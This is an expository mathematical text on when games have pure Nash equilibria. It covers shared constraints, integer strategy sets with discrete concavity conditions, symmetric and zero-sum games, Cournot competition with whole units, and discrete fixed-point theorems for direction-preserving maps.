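Suppose a player enters a room with probability $x$ and, once inside, opens a box with probability $y$. The player wants the box to be opened exactly a quarter of the time and has payoff $-(xy - 1/4)^2$. The best policies form the curve $xy = 1/4$ in the unit square. This curve contains $(1, 1/4)$ and $(1/4, 1)$ but not their midpoint, so it is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. If we describe a policy by $x$ and the frequency $z = xy$ instead, the same policies form the straight segment $z = 1/4$. If the target is zero, the best policies are those with $x = 0$ or $y = 0$, which form an L. The curve and the L are both contractible. Gemp and colleagues prove that best-response sets are contractible throughout their class of games, which gives an equilibrium in which no player randomises over policies.

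In *Weak local Nash equilibrium*, Biasi and Monis (2013) prove that a local equilibrium, weaker than a Nash equilibrium, exists for a much more general class of strategy sets than the compact convex ones.

### Shared constraints

Non-convex regions can also arise when each player's own strategy set is convex but shared constraints limit the players' joint choices. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, September 2025) studies games in which each player $i$ chooses from a compact, convex set $X_i$ and the strategy profile $x$ must satisfy $c_j(x) \ge \alpha_j$ for every constraint $j$. A constrained equilibrium is a feasible profile in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy that keeps the profile feasible.

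Each payoff and each $c_j$ must be concave in any one player's strategy when the others' strategies are fixed. Each player's set of feasible strategies is then convex, but the joint region may not be. In one of the paper's examples, two players choose contributions $x_1$ and $x_2$ from $[0,1]$ subject to $x_1x_2 \le 0.15$. The profiles $(1, 0.15)$ and $(0.15, 1)$ are feasible, but their midpoint is not.

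Their existence theorem states that a constrained equilibrium exists if the feasible region is non-empty and a regularity condition of Mangasarian and Fromovitz holds, which requires a direction that loosens all the binding constraints at once. The proof uses contractibility in place of joint convexity:

1. Take one connected piece of the feasible region. Contract it by moving each player's strategy in turn to the centre of that player's feasible options.
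2. Subtract a small multiple of $\|x_i\|^2$ from each payoff, so that best responses are unique and vary continuously.
3. Let the players respond one after another, since simultaneous responses could leave the feasible region. This gives a continuous map from the piece to itself, which has a fixed point if the piece is contractible.
4. Let the subtracted terms shrink to zero. The fixed points have a limit, which is an equilibrium of the original game.

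The first step can fail because the contraction need not end at a single point. Let two players choose points $p$ and $q$ from the unit disc subject to $p \cdot q \ge 1/2$, with the payoffs of the circle game, $-\|p-q\|^2$ and $-\|q-Rp\|^2$. The constraint is linear in each player's strategy. Where it binds, the players can loosen it together by moving towards each other or, if they are at the same point, by moving outwards. Moving each player to the centre of their options makes $p$ and $q$ point in the same direction, but that can still be any direction.

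This game has no constrained equilibrium. Player 1's feasible options are symmetric about the line through $q$, so the unique best response $p$ points in the same direction as $q$. Player 2 can then gain by turning $q$ slightly towards $Rp$, unless $q$ is the only feasible choice. That happens only when $p$ has length 1/2 and $q$ has length 1, and player 1 would then move to $q$. The regularity condition is therefore too weak if it allows the loosening direction to involve both players.

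An equilibrium exists if each player can always loosen the binding constraints on their own. In that case, every player has a feasible option whatever the others choose, and Debreu's theorem already applies. The contribution game is an example, since a player can always reduce a positive contribution.

Debreu's requirement that each player always have a permitted choice, whatever the others choose, also matters when constraints are not shared. In another example by Jordan and Kamgarpour, each of two players wants to choose as small a number as possible from $[0,1]$, but may choose only if the other player's number is at least 1/2. At any feasible profile both numbers are at least 1/2, so each player would gain by switching to 0, even though this would leave the other with no permitted choice. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

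The paper's computational result concerns potential games, in which a single function of the strategy profile captures every player's gain or loss from a unilateral change. A constrained equilibrium exists in these games because any profile that maximises this function over the compact feasible region is one. The players start from a profile that satisfies every constraint strictly, and each repeatedly adjusts their own strategy in the direction that most increases their payoff. A logarithmic penalty, which grows without limit as a constraint nears binding, keeps every step feasible.

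If the payoffs and constraints are smooth and a stronger regularity condition holds near the boundary, the number of steps the method needs to find a profile from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ is at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^3$. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies this bound by eight, compared with four for an earlier method that handles games without shared constraints. The players do not need to communicate outside the game. In simulations, the method approached equilibrium in the contribution game and in a network game where five players send traffic over links, two of which have limited capacity.

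### Sets with more than one piece

None of these theorems applies to integer strategy sets, because they all require connected sets. In a contractible set, the shrinking map traces a continuous path from each point to $z_0$. A continuous path between two different integers would have to pass through non-integer values, so a set of integers is contractible only if it has a single element. Acyclic sets and the strategy sets in Kosowsky's theorem must also be connected.

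A stronger topological theorem could not remove this restriction. Suppose a compact strategy set consists of two separate closed pieces, as any finite set with at least two points does. Choose a point $a$ in the first piece and a point $b$ in the second, and let $f$ send every point in the first piece to $b$ and every point in the second to $a$. This map is continuous because the pieces do not touch, and it has no fixed point. The two-player game built from $f$ as above has continuous payoffs and unique best responses but no pure equilibrium. For the set $\{0,1\}$, this game is Matching Pennies. The same construction works for the lot-sizing firm, whose options in a single period are an isolated point and a segment.

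## Concave and single-peaked payoffs on the integers

No topological theorem covers integer strategy sets, so any guarantee of a pure equilibrium must come from conditions on the payoffs. Suppose each player chooses one whole number from 1 to $m$ (some examples start at 0). The natural conditions to try are discrete versions of concavity, which guarantee a pure equilibrium when the game is also symmetric.

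### Four conditions on payoffs

| Condition on a player's payoff | Meaning | Example that fails the next condition |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked | as the player's own strategy rises, the payoff never falls and then rises | payoffs 0, 1, 3 from strategies 0, 1, 2 |
| Decreasing marginal payoff | each further unit adds no more than the one before | $s_1s_2$, with both strategies from 0 to 2 |
| Concave-extensible | some concave function on the whole region agrees with the payoff at every integer profile | a 3×3 game described below |
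| Integrally concave | the cube-by-cube extension of the payoff is concave on the whole region | |

Each condition implies the ones above it. Single-peakedness and decreasing marginal payoff concern only the player's own strategy, with the rivals' strategies fixed. Concave extensibility and integral concavity concern the whole profile, so they also limit how a player's payoff changes when rivals move. For example, if player 1's payoff is $s_1s_2$, each unit of $s_1$ adds $s_2$, so marginal payoffs never increase. But the payoff is 0 at $(0,0)$ and 4 at $(2,2)$, so a concave function with those values would have to be at least 2 at the midpoint $(1,1)$, where the payoff is only 1.

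Paola Favati and Fabio Tardella introduced integral concavity in 1990, in its mirror-image form for convex functions. For any point $y$ in the region, let $N(y)$ be the integer points that differ from $y$ by less than 1 in every coordinate. These are the corners of the smallest grid cell that contains $y$. The cube-by-cube extension is

$$\tilde u(y) = \max\Big\{\sum_{z \in N(y)} \alpha_z u(z) : \sum \alpha_z z = y,\ \sum \alpha_z = 1,\ \alpha_z \ge 0\Big\}.$$

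For the payoff $-(s_1-s_2)^2$, the extension at $(1/2, 1/2)$ is 0, because that point is the midpoint of $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, where the payoff is 0. The extension is always concave within a single cube, but integral concavity requires it to be concave over the whole domain. Since the extension agrees with the payoff at integer points, integral concavity implies concave extensibility, as *Recent Progress on Integrally Convex Functions* (2022) notes for the convex case.

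When marginal payoffs are decreasing, a player who cannot gain by moving one step up or down cannot gain by any larger move. This is a practical advantage over single-peakedness, under which the one-step check can fail on a flat stretch. For example, if strategies 0, 1 and 2 give payoffs of 0, 0 and 1, a player at 0 gains nothing from one step but gains 1 from two.

### What symmetry adds

Even integral concavity does not guarantee an equilibrium in integers by itself, since Matching Pennies satisfies it. Nor does it guarantee one when the players have more integers to choose from. With $x$ and $y$ from 0 to 9, the payoffs $-(x+y-9)^2$ and $-(x-y)^2$ are both integrally concave, but they give the same best responses as Sagratella's first game, which has no equilibrium in integers.

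A game is symmetric if all players have the same strategy set and the same payoff formula, which depends only on a player's own strategy and on how many rivals choose each strategy. Matching Pennies is not symmetric in this sense, since one player wants to match and the other to differ. Shapley points out in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that it is symmetric in a wider sense, which allows strategies to be renamed when the players swap roles. The theorems below need the narrower definition.

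They also require the game to stay the same when any two players are swapped. *Some Structure Properties of Finite Normal-Form Games* (2019) shows that a weaker symmetry does not guarantee a pure equilibrium, even with two strategies per player. Suppose three players sit in a ring, each choosing 0 or 1 and wanting to differ from the player on the left. The game stays the same when the players are rotated around the ring, but whatever they choose, some player matches the player on the left and gains by switching.

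### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a matrix of the row player's payoffs describes the whole game. Shapley proved in 1964 that it is enough to look at small parts of the matrix:

> *Shapley's theorem.* If every 2×2 submatrix of a finite two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium, so does the whole game.

Let $v$ be the row player's expected payoff in a mixed equilibrium.

1. Take the column $j$ with the fewest entries above $v$, and suppose it has at least one, in row $i$.
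2. Row $i$ also has an entry of at most $v$, in some column $j'$. Otherwise the row player could guarantee more than $v$ by choosing row $i$.
3. Column $j'$ has at least as many entries above $v$ as column $j$, and none of them is in row $i$. So in some other row $i'$, column $j'$ has an entry above $v$ and column $j$ does not.
4. In the submatrix formed by these two rows and two columns, the entries above $v$ lie on one diagonal and the rest on the other. As in Matching Pennies, one player always gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption.

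So column $j$ has no entry above $v$. By the same argument, some row has no entry below $v$, and the cell where this row and column $j$ cross is a pure equilibrium.

The assumption is restrictive. Shapley shows that if it holds and each player has at least two strategies, then one player has two strategies such that the best outcome of one is no better than the worst outcome of the other. Larger submatrices can replace the 2×2 ones if no two payoffs in the same row or column are equal. With ties, this can fail. In the matrix with rows $(1,0,-1)$, $(-2,0,2)$ and $(2,-1,3)$, any two columns form a game with a pure equilibrium, but the full matrix has none.

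The theorem also depends on the zero-sum assumption, as another game in Shapley's paper shows. With suitable numbers for the players' rankings, it is:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Centre | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Every 2×2 part of this game has a pure equilibrium. In the full game, somebody can gain by moving from every cell.

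Single-peaked payoffs reduce the number of submatrices to check. *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) reports a 1991 theorem of Tadeusz Radzik for zero-sum games in which each player's payoff is single-peaked in that player's own strategy. Such a game has a pure equilibrium if and only if every submatrix along the diagonal has one. *Characterization of optimal strategies in matrix games with convexity properties* (Radzik, 2000) shows that matrix games with closely related properties have optimal mixed strategies of a very simple form, even when they have no pure equilibrium.

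Neither theorem uses symmetry, but when the game is symmetric, submatrices are not needed. In a symmetric zero-sum game, $\pi(x,y) = -\pi(y,x)$, where $\pi(x,y)$ is the payoff from playing $x$ against $y$, so every strategy gets 0 against itself. Strategy $x$ beats $y$ if $\pi(x,y) > 0$. Duersch and colleagues call the game a generalised Rock-Paper-Scissors if every strategy loses to some other strategy.

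> A symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a pure equilibrium if and only if it is not a generalised Rock-Paper-Scissors.

If nothing beats $y$, then $(y,y)$ is an equilibrium, since both players get 0 and neither can get more by deviating. Conversely, suppose $(x,y)$ is an equilibrium. Each player could get 0 by copying the other, so each gets at least 0, and since the payoffs sum to zero, each gets exactly 0. So no strategy gets more than 0 against $y$, which means nothing beats $y$.

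Single-peakedness guarantees that such an unbeaten strategy exists:

> *Theorem of Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper.* Every finite symmetric two-player zero-sum game with single-peaked payoffs has a pure equilibrium.

Number the strategies from 1 to $m$ in the order that makes payoffs single-peaked. If no strategy loses to a lower-numbered one, nothing beats $m$. Otherwise let $\ell$ be the lowest-numbered strategy that loses to a lower one, and let $k$ be a lower strategy that beats it. Then nothing beats $\ell - 1$:

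1. No lower strategy beats $\ell - 1$, by the choice of $\ell$.
2. Let $x$ be $\ell$ or any higher strategy. Against $k$, strategy $k$ gets 0 and $\ell$ gets less. The payoff has already fallen by $\ell$, so it cannot rise again, and $x$ also gets less than 0. So $k$ beats $x$.
3. Now consider the payoffs against $x$. Strategy $k$ gets more than 0 and $x$ itself gets 0. Strategy $\ell - 1$ is either $k$ or lies between $k$ and $x$, so by single-peakedness it gets at least 0. So $x$ does not beat $\ell - 1$.

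A game can have a pure equilibrium without single-peaked payoffs. For example, if we add a fourth strategy to Rock-Paper-Scissors that beats the other three, it is a pure equilibrium for both players to choose it, but no ordering of the four strategies makes the payoffs single-peaked.

The theorem also applies to symmetric games that are not zero-sum if players care only about the difference between their payoff and their rival's. Suppose two firms sell $x$ and $y$ units at a price of $10 - x - y$, and each unit costs 1. The difference in profits is

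$$(x-y)(9-x-y) = (9x - x^2) - (9y - y^2),$$

so each firm maximises $9x - x^2$ by making 4 or 5 units, whatever the other does. If the firms care about profit itself, making 3 units each is an equilibrium and earns them more. Biologists and economists use the relative-payoff version to study imitation in small populations, where a strategy survives if nobody who departs from it ends up ahead of the others.

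### Symmetric games with other payoffs

A symmetric game that is not zero-sum may have no pure-strategy equilibrium, even if its payoffs are single-peaked or its marginal payoffs are decreasing. *Pure strategy equilibria in finite symmetric concave games* (Iimura and Watanabe, 2015) gives a two-player example. The table lists a player's payoff for each pair of strategies, and by symmetry it applies to both players.

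| Own strategy | Rival plays 0 | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In every column, the second step up adds no more than the first. But the best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and the best response to 2 is 0. No two strategies are best responses to each other, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Concave extensibility is not enough either. In their earlier paper, Iimura and Watanabe describe a symmetric game with strategies 0, 1 and 2 whose payoff we can write as the smallest of three linear functions:

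$$u_1(s_1,s_2) = \min\{\,s_1 + 5s_2 - 2,\ \ s_1 - 4s_2 + 7,\ \ 4 - 2s_1 - s_2\,\}.$$

| Own strategy | Rival plays 0 | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The minimum of linear functions is concave, so the payoff is concave-extensible. The best responses again form a cycle, from 0 to 2 to 1 and back to 0. Integral concavity fails at $(1, 1/2)$. The payoffs at the nearest integer profiles, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, are −1 and 1, so the cube-by-cube extension is 0 there. But $(1, 1/2)$ is also halfway between $(0,1)$ and $(2,0)$, where the payoffs are 3 and 0, so a concave function with those values would have to be at least 1.5 at $(1, 1/2)$.

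With integral concavity, a pure equilibrium always exists:

Iimura and Watanabe proved that if every player in a finite symmetric game chooses an integer from 1 to $m$ and the payoffs are integrally concave, the game has a pure equilibrium in which any two players' strategies differ by at most one.

For the proof, let $D(x; r)$ be what a player gains by moving from $x$ to $x+1$ when the rivals play $r$, and let $r + e_j$ be the same list with rival $j$ one unit higher. Integral concavity implies

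$$D(x; r) \le D(x-1; r+e_j). \qquad (*)$$

To see why, take the four profiles $(x+1, r)$, $(x, r)$, $(x, r+e_j)$ and $(x-1, r+e_j)$. The first and last have the same midpoint as the middle two. The middle two are the only integer profiles less than one unit from that midpoint in every coordinate, so the extension at the midpoint equals their average payoff. Concavity requires this to be at least the average payoff of the first and last, and rearranging gives $(*)$.

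The rest of the proof looks for an equilibrium among profiles where everyone plays $z$ or $z+1$.

1. If everyone playing the same $z$ is an equilibrium for some $z$, the theorem holds. Otherwise, at each such profile, every player gains by moving up or every player gains by moving down. It cannot be both, because marginal payoffs decrease. Players at 1 can only move up and players at $m$ can only move down, so for some $z$ they want to move up from $z$ and down from $z+1$.
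2. Let $a_k$ be the gain from moving from $z$ to $z+1$ when $k$ of the $n-1$ rivals play $z+1$ and the rest play $z$. By symmetry it doesn't matter which rivals these are. Step 1 gives $a_0 > 0$ and $a_{n-1} < 0$, so there is some $k$ with $a_{k-1} > 0 \ge a_k$.
3. Let $k$ players choose $z+1$ and the other $n-k$ choose $z$. A player at $z+1$ would lose $a_{k-1}$ by moving down, and a player at $z$ would gain only $a_k \le 0$ by moving up.
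4. By $(*)$, a player at $z+1$ who moved up to $z+2$ would gain at most $a_k$, which is not positive. Also by $(*)$, a player at $z$ who moved down to $z-1$ would lose at least $a_{k-1}$, which is positive.

No one-step change helps anyone, and because marginal payoffs decrease, no larger change does either.

A game that satisfies $(*)$ can also have equilibria that are not of this form. Sagratella's symmetric game with payoffs $72x - 7xy - \tfrac92x^2$ satisfies $(*)$, and its equilibria include $(4,5)$, which has this form, and $(3,6)$, which does not.

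The proof also gives a method for finding an equilibrium. Iimura and Watanabe check the profiles where everyone plays the same strategy, and if none is an equilibrium, they move players from $z$ to $z+1$ one at a time. This takes at most $4(m+n-1)$ evaluations of a payoff function. With 10 players and 100 strategies each, that is 436 evaluations, while the game has $10^{20}$ profiles. Bisection would be faster still, because each stage searches for a sign change between two known endpoints.

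When $m = 2$, every payoff is integrally concave, so every symmetric game with two strategies has a pure equilibrium, as Shih-Fen Cheng and colleagues had proved in 2004. Suppose ten identical firms decide whether to enter a market. Each entrant earns $10 - 3k$ if $k$ firms enter, and a firm that stays out earns 0. Three entrants would earn 1 each, but if a fourth firm entered, each would earn −2. In a pure equilibrium, therefore, three firms enter and seven stay out, even though the firms are identical.

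*Discrete Convex Analysis* (2022) calls concavity over the whole profile a somewhat stringent assumption, since it restricts how a player's payoff responds to rivals. Under this assumption, though, a player's gain from choosing a higher number can still fall and then rise as a rival's number increases. In one of Iimura and Watanabe's examples, two players each choose −1, 0 or 1. Both get −1 if neither chooses 0, and both get 0 otherwise. Moving from −1 to 0 gains a player 1 if the rival is at −1, nothing if the rival is at 0, and 1 if the rival is at 1.

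### Two simpler conditions

The proof uses $(*)$ only to find out whether certain gains are positive or negative, and only where everyone plays $z$ or $z+1$. In their 2015 paper, Iimura and Watanabe therefore replace integral concavity with decreasing marginal payoffs and two conditions that are easier to check. Both concern rivals' strategies $r$ that consist only of $z$ and $z+1$:

- *Downward condition.* Suppose a player at $z$ would gain by moving down to $z-1$. If a rival first moves down from $z+1$ to $z$, the player would lose by moving up to $z+1$.
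- *Upward condition.* Suppose a player at $z+1$ would gain by moving up to $z+2$. If a rival first moves up from $z$ to $z+1$, the player would still do better at $z+1$ than at $z$.

Under these three assumptions, a finite symmetric game again has a pure equilibrium in which strategies differ by at most one. None of the three is redundant. The game in the first 3×3 table above breaks only the downward condition. When the opponent plays 2, moving down from 1 to 0 gains 1, but when the opponent plays 1, moving up from 1 to 2 also gains 1. Numbering the strategies in reverse order gives a game that breaks only the upward condition. The game in the next table satisfies both conditions but does not have decreasing marginal payoffs.

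| Own strategy | Rival plays 0 | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 | Rival plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each player's best response is one step above the rival's strategy, except that the best response to 3 is 0, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In the last column the payoff falls from 2 to −1 and then rises. The example needs four strategies because, with two players and three strategies, the downward and upward conditions alone guarantee a pure equilibrium.

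### Identical firms that sell whole units

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price $f(Q)$ depends on total output $Q$ through the inverse demand function $f$. Suppose every firm has the same cost function $c$. A firm that makes $x$ units while its rivals make $a$ in total earns $f(a+x)x - c(x)$.

> If outputs are integers from 0 to some capacity, $f$ is concave and never increases, and $c$ is convex, the game has a pure equilibrium in which any two firms' outputs differ by at most one.

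Let $D(x;a)$ be the profit from one more unit. A firm that makes one unit less while a rival makes one more leaves total output unchanged, so most of the terms cancel:

$$D(x-1;a+1) - D(x;a) = \big[f(a+x) - f(a+x+1)\big] + \big[c(x+1) - 2c(x) + c(x-1)\big].$$

The first bracket is at least 0 because the price never rises with output, and the second because cost is convex. This is inequality $(*)$, and it implies both the downward and the upward condition. Marginal profit also has to decrease, which means that the following expression must not be positive:

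$$x\big[f(a+x+1) - 2f(a+x) + f(a+x-1)\big] + \big[f(a+x+1) - f(a+x-1)\big] - \big[c(x+1) - 2c(x) + c(x-1)\big].$$

Only the first of its three terms needs $f$ to be concave.

Iimura and Watanabe study an example with three firms, $f(Q) = 2000 - 0.5Q^{1.6}$, $c(x) = 10 + 0.01x^{1.2}$ and a capacity of 180 units. Using their method, they find an equilibrium at $(46, 46, 45)$. A firm's gain from making 46 units rather than 45 is about 19.2 if both rivals make 45, 0.9 if one of them makes 46, and −17.4 if both do. Two firms therefore make the extra unit and the third does not. The firms making 46 units each earn about 31,666 and the firm making 45 earns about 30,978, although all three have the same costs.

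Iimura and Watanabe (2016), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Finite Symmetric Concave Games*, show that demand need not be concave if the industry's total revenue $Qf(Q)$ is concave, $f$ never increases and $c$ is convex. This covers convex demand curves such as $f(Q) = 100/(Q+1)$. M. McManus had shown that identical firms with convex costs have a Cournot equilibrium whatever the inverse demand function, and Kukushkin (1993), in *Cournot Oligopoly with "Almost" Identical Convex Costs*, proves that this remains true when outputs must be integers. The concavity assumptions also give each firm's profit a single peak, so only one-unit changes need to be checked.

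The same method covers some public-goods games. Suppose each player $i$ contributes $s_i$ units and receives $g(s_i) + h(s_1 + \dots + s_n)$, with $g$ and $h$ concave. When one player contributes a unit less and another a unit more, the total stays the same, so $(*)$ follows from the concavity of $g$ alone.

### Beyond zero-sum games

The theorem of Duersch and colleagues needs only single-peaked payoffs but covers only zero-sum games with two players. Two broader classes of symmetric games retain enough of the zero-sum structure for single-peakedness to suffice:

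- In a *weakly unilaterally competitive* game, a change of strategy that helps the player who makes it never helps anyone else.
- In a game with *weak payoff externalities*, a change of strategy affects the payoff of the player who makes it more than it affects anyone else's.

In both classes, if a player changes strategy and their own payoff stays the same, everyone else's payoff also stays the same. Iimura, Maruta and Watanabe (2016), in *Equilibria in Games with Weak Payoff Externalities*, prove that a finite symmetric game in either class with single-peaked payoffs has a pure equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. Single-peakedness cannot simply be dropped, because Rock-Paper-Scissors is weakly unilaterally competitive and has no pure equilibrium.

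Their proof relies on a property that both classes share: a player prefers $y$ to $x$ when the others all play $x$ if and only if the player prefers $y$ to $x$ when the others all play $y$. In a two-player symmetric zero-sum game, both conditions mean that $y$ beats $x$.

Suppose everyone starts at the same strategy and, whenever it is not an equilibrium, everyone moves to the same best response to it. Suppose also that this process cycles, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lowest and highest strategies in the cycle. Players moved to $a$ from some $x > a$, so they prefer $a$ to $x$ when the others play $x$. By the shared property, they also prefer $a$ to $x$ when the others play $a$. Since $a < x \le b$, single-peakedness implies that they then prefer $a$ to $b$ as well. The same reasoning from the other end shows that they prefer $b$ to $a$ when the others play $b$ and so, by the shared property,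 also when the others play $a$. This is a contradiction, so the process must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

Two-player games with weak payoff externalities do not even need single-peaked payoffs to have an equilibrium. Any change of strategy that helps the player who makes it also raises the sum of the two payoffs, so a profile with the largest sum is an equilibrium.

With three or more players, a stricter form of competition guarantees a pure equilibrium without symmetry or single-peaked payoffs. In a unilaterally competitive game, a change of strategy helps the player who makes it exactly when it hurts everyone else. Iimura (2017), in *Unilaterally competitive games with more than two players*, proves that every such game with more than two players has a pure equilibrium, whether the strategy sets are finite or infinite. Two-player unilaterally competitive games may have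 none, as Matching Pennies shows.

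## Fixed-point theorems for integer points

Most of the results in the previous section assume interchangeable players or strict competition between them. For other integer games, one approach is to repeat the classical proof with a theorem that guarantees a fixed point with integer coordinates. Every map on a finite set is continuous, so assuming continuity is not enough to guarantee a fixed point. These theorems instead limit how differently a map can move neighbouring points.

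In one dimension, let $f$ send each integer from 0 to $m$ to an integer in the same range. At each $x$, draw an arrow to the right if $f(x) > x$ and to the left if $f(x) < x$. An arrow at 0 must point right, and an arrow at $m$ must point left. If neighbouring arrows never point in opposite directions, some point has no arrow and is therefore fixed.

### Direction-preserving maps and integrally convex sets

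Call two integer points adjacent if they differ by at most 1 in every coordinate. In the plane a point has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. A map $f$ is direction preserving if, for all adjacent points $x$ and $x'$ and every coordinate $i$,

$$f_i(x) > x_i \quad \text{implies} \quad f_i(x') \ge x'_i.$$

For a set-valued map $\Gamma$, the same rule applies with $f(x)$ replaced by the point nearest to $x$ in the convex hull of $\Gamma(x)$.

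The domain also needs a substitute for convexity. A set $X$ of integer points is integrally convex if every point $y$ of its convex hull lies in the convex hull of the points of $X$ that differ from $y$ by less than 1 in every coordinate. In the plane, this means that the part of the hull inside each unit grid square is the convex hull of the square's corners that belong to $X$.

A full rectangle of integer points is integrally convex. The pair $\{(0,0), (2,1)\}$ is not, although the segment between them contains no other integer point. The only integer points close enough to the midpoint $(1, 1/2)$ are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are not in the set. *Shapley-Folkman-type Theorem for Integrally Convex Sets* (2023) notes that every set of 0-1 vectors is integrally convex, and that an integrally convex set contains every integer point of its convex hull.

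### Iimura's theorem and its correction

In 2003 Takuya Iimura published a fixed-point theorem for direction-preserving maps with a weaker condition on the domain. It required only that every point of the hull be within 1, in every coordinate, of some member of $X$. Iimura, Murota and Tamura (2004), in *Discrete Fixed Point Theorem Reconsidered*, gave a counterexample with five points in three-dimensional space:

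| Point | Sent to | Displacement towards the nearest point of the image's hull |
|---|---|---|
| $a = (0,1,0)$ | $e$ | $(4, -1, 1)$ |
| $b = (1,0,0)$ | $e$ | $(3, 0, 1)$ |
| $c = (2,0,0)$ | $a$ and $e$ | $(0, 1/2, 1/2)$ |
| $d = (3,0,0)$ | $a$ | $(-3, 1, 0)$ |
| $e = (4,0,1)$ | $a$ | $(-4, 1, -1)$ |

Only consecutive points in the table are adjacent, and no coordinate of the displacement changes from positive to negative, or back, between them. The map is therefore direction preserving, but no point belongs to its own image. The set is not integrally convex, because the midpoint of $a$ and $e$ is $(2, 1/2, 1/2)$ and $c$ is the only member of the set close enough to it. Danilov and Koshevoy also noticed the error in Iimura's proof and proved a theorem similar to the corrected one:

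> *Theorem of Iimura, Murota and Tamura.* Let $X$ be a non-empty, finite, integrally convex set. Let $\Gamma$ assign to each point of $X$ a non-empty subset of $X$ without holes. If $\Gamma$ is direction preserving, then some $x$ in $X$ satisfies $x \in \Gamma(x)$.

The proof turns the discrete problem into a continuous one and then recovers an integer solution.

1. *Triangulate.* Divide the convex hull of $X$ into simplices (segments, triangles, tetrahedra and so on) whose corners belong to $X$, with each simplex inside a single unit cube. To do this, lift each $x$ in $X$ to the height $\sum x_i^2$ and look at the underside of the convex hull of the lifted points. Because $X$ is integrally convex, the flat faces of the underside project onto pieces that fit inside unit cubes. A tiny change to the heights splits any piece that is not already a simplex.
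2. *Extend the map.* For each $x$ in $X$, let $\gamma(x)$ be the point nearest to $x$ in the hull of $\Gamma(x)$. Extend $\gamma$ linearly across each simplex. The result is a continuous map from the hull of $X$ to itself.
3. *Apply Brouwer's theorem.* The extended map has a fixed point $y$. Write $y = \sum \lambda_x x$ as a weighted average of the corners of its simplex, leaving out any corner with zero weight. Since $\gamma(y) = y$ and $\gamma$ is linear on the simplex, $\sum \lambda_x(\gamma(x) - x) = 0$.
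4. *Return to a corner.* The corners lie in one unit cube, so they are all adjacent. In each coordinate, the displacements $\gamma(x) - x$ cannot include both a positive and a negative number, so they can only average to zero if they are all zero. Hence $\gamma(x) = x$ at each of these corners. Such an $x$ is an integer point in the hull of $\Gamma(x)$, and it belongs to $\Gamma(x)$ because $\Gamma(x)$ has no holes.

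Iimura had applied the 2003 theorem to games and to markets with indivisible goods. Iimura and colleagues point out that both applications remain valid after the correction because their domains are rectangular. If each player chooses from a range of consecutive integers, the strategy profiles form a rectangle or a higher-dimensional box, which is integrally convex.

### Direction preservation in games

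Suppose each player's payoff is single-peaked, so that the best responses to any rival profile are consecutive integers. A player wants to move up at a profile if all their best responses are higher than their current strategy, and down if all are lower. The theorem guarantees a pure equilibrium if no player wants to move up at one profile and down at an adjacent one.

This is the same as requiring that a player's best responses to any two adjacent rival profiles have a strategy in common. Suppose they have none, so that the best responses to $r$ are all at most $b$ and those to $r'$ are all at least $b+1$. The player then wants to move down at $(b+1, r)$ and up at $(b, r')$, which are adjacent profiles, so the condition fails. Conversely, if the two sets of best responses overlap, a strategy above the first set and a strategy below the second are at least two apart, so the corresponding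 profiles are not adjacent.

A player who always has a unique best response must therefore have the same one against every rival profile. Any movement in best responses has to pass through a tie. For example, let two players choose integers from 0 to 2, with payoffs

$$u_1 = -(2s_1 - s_2)^2, \qquad u_2 = -(2s_2 + s_1 - 2)^2.$$

| Rival's strategy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's best responses | 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
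| Player 2's best responses | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

Neighbouring entries in each row overlap, so the theorem applies. The pure equilibria are $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Existence here depends on the ties. If we add $0.01 s_1$ to player 1's payoff and subtract $0.01 s_2$ from player 2's, player 1's best responses become 0, 1 and 1, and player 2's become 1, 0 and 0, so the perturbed game has no pure equilibrium.

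Matching Pennies, in the form of Example A, violates the condition. Player 2 wants to match player 1, so player 2 wants to move down at $(0,1)$ and up at $(1,0)$, which are diagonal neighbours. Player 1 wants to differ, so player 1 wants to move up at $(0,0)$ and down at $(1,1)$, which are also diagonal neighbours. Neither player reverses direction along a side of the square, so Matching Pennies would satisfy a condition that ignored diagonal neighbours.

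In any game with two strategies per player, all the profiles are adjacent to one another. The condition then holds only if every player has a strategy that is a best response to whatever the others play. These strategies clearly form an equilibrium, so no theorem is needed to show that one exists.

### Weaker direction conditions

Other conditions allow more movement. Write $g(x)$ for the displacement $f(x) - x$, so that a fixed point of $f$ is a zero of $g$. Yang (2009), in *Discrete fixed point analysis and its applications*, proves fixed-point theorems under local gross direction preservation, which requires

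$$g(x) \cdot g(x') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all adjacent } x \text{ and } x'.$$

Individual coordinates of the two displacements may now have opposite signs, as long as the angle between the displacements is at most 90 degrees. Only the last step of the proof changes. Taking the inner product of both sides of $\sum \lambda_x g(x) = 0$ with $g(x')$, where $x'$ is a corner with positive weight, gives a sum of nonnegative terms that equals zero. Every term is therefore zero, including $\lambda_{x'}\|g(x')\|^2$, so $g(x') = 0$.

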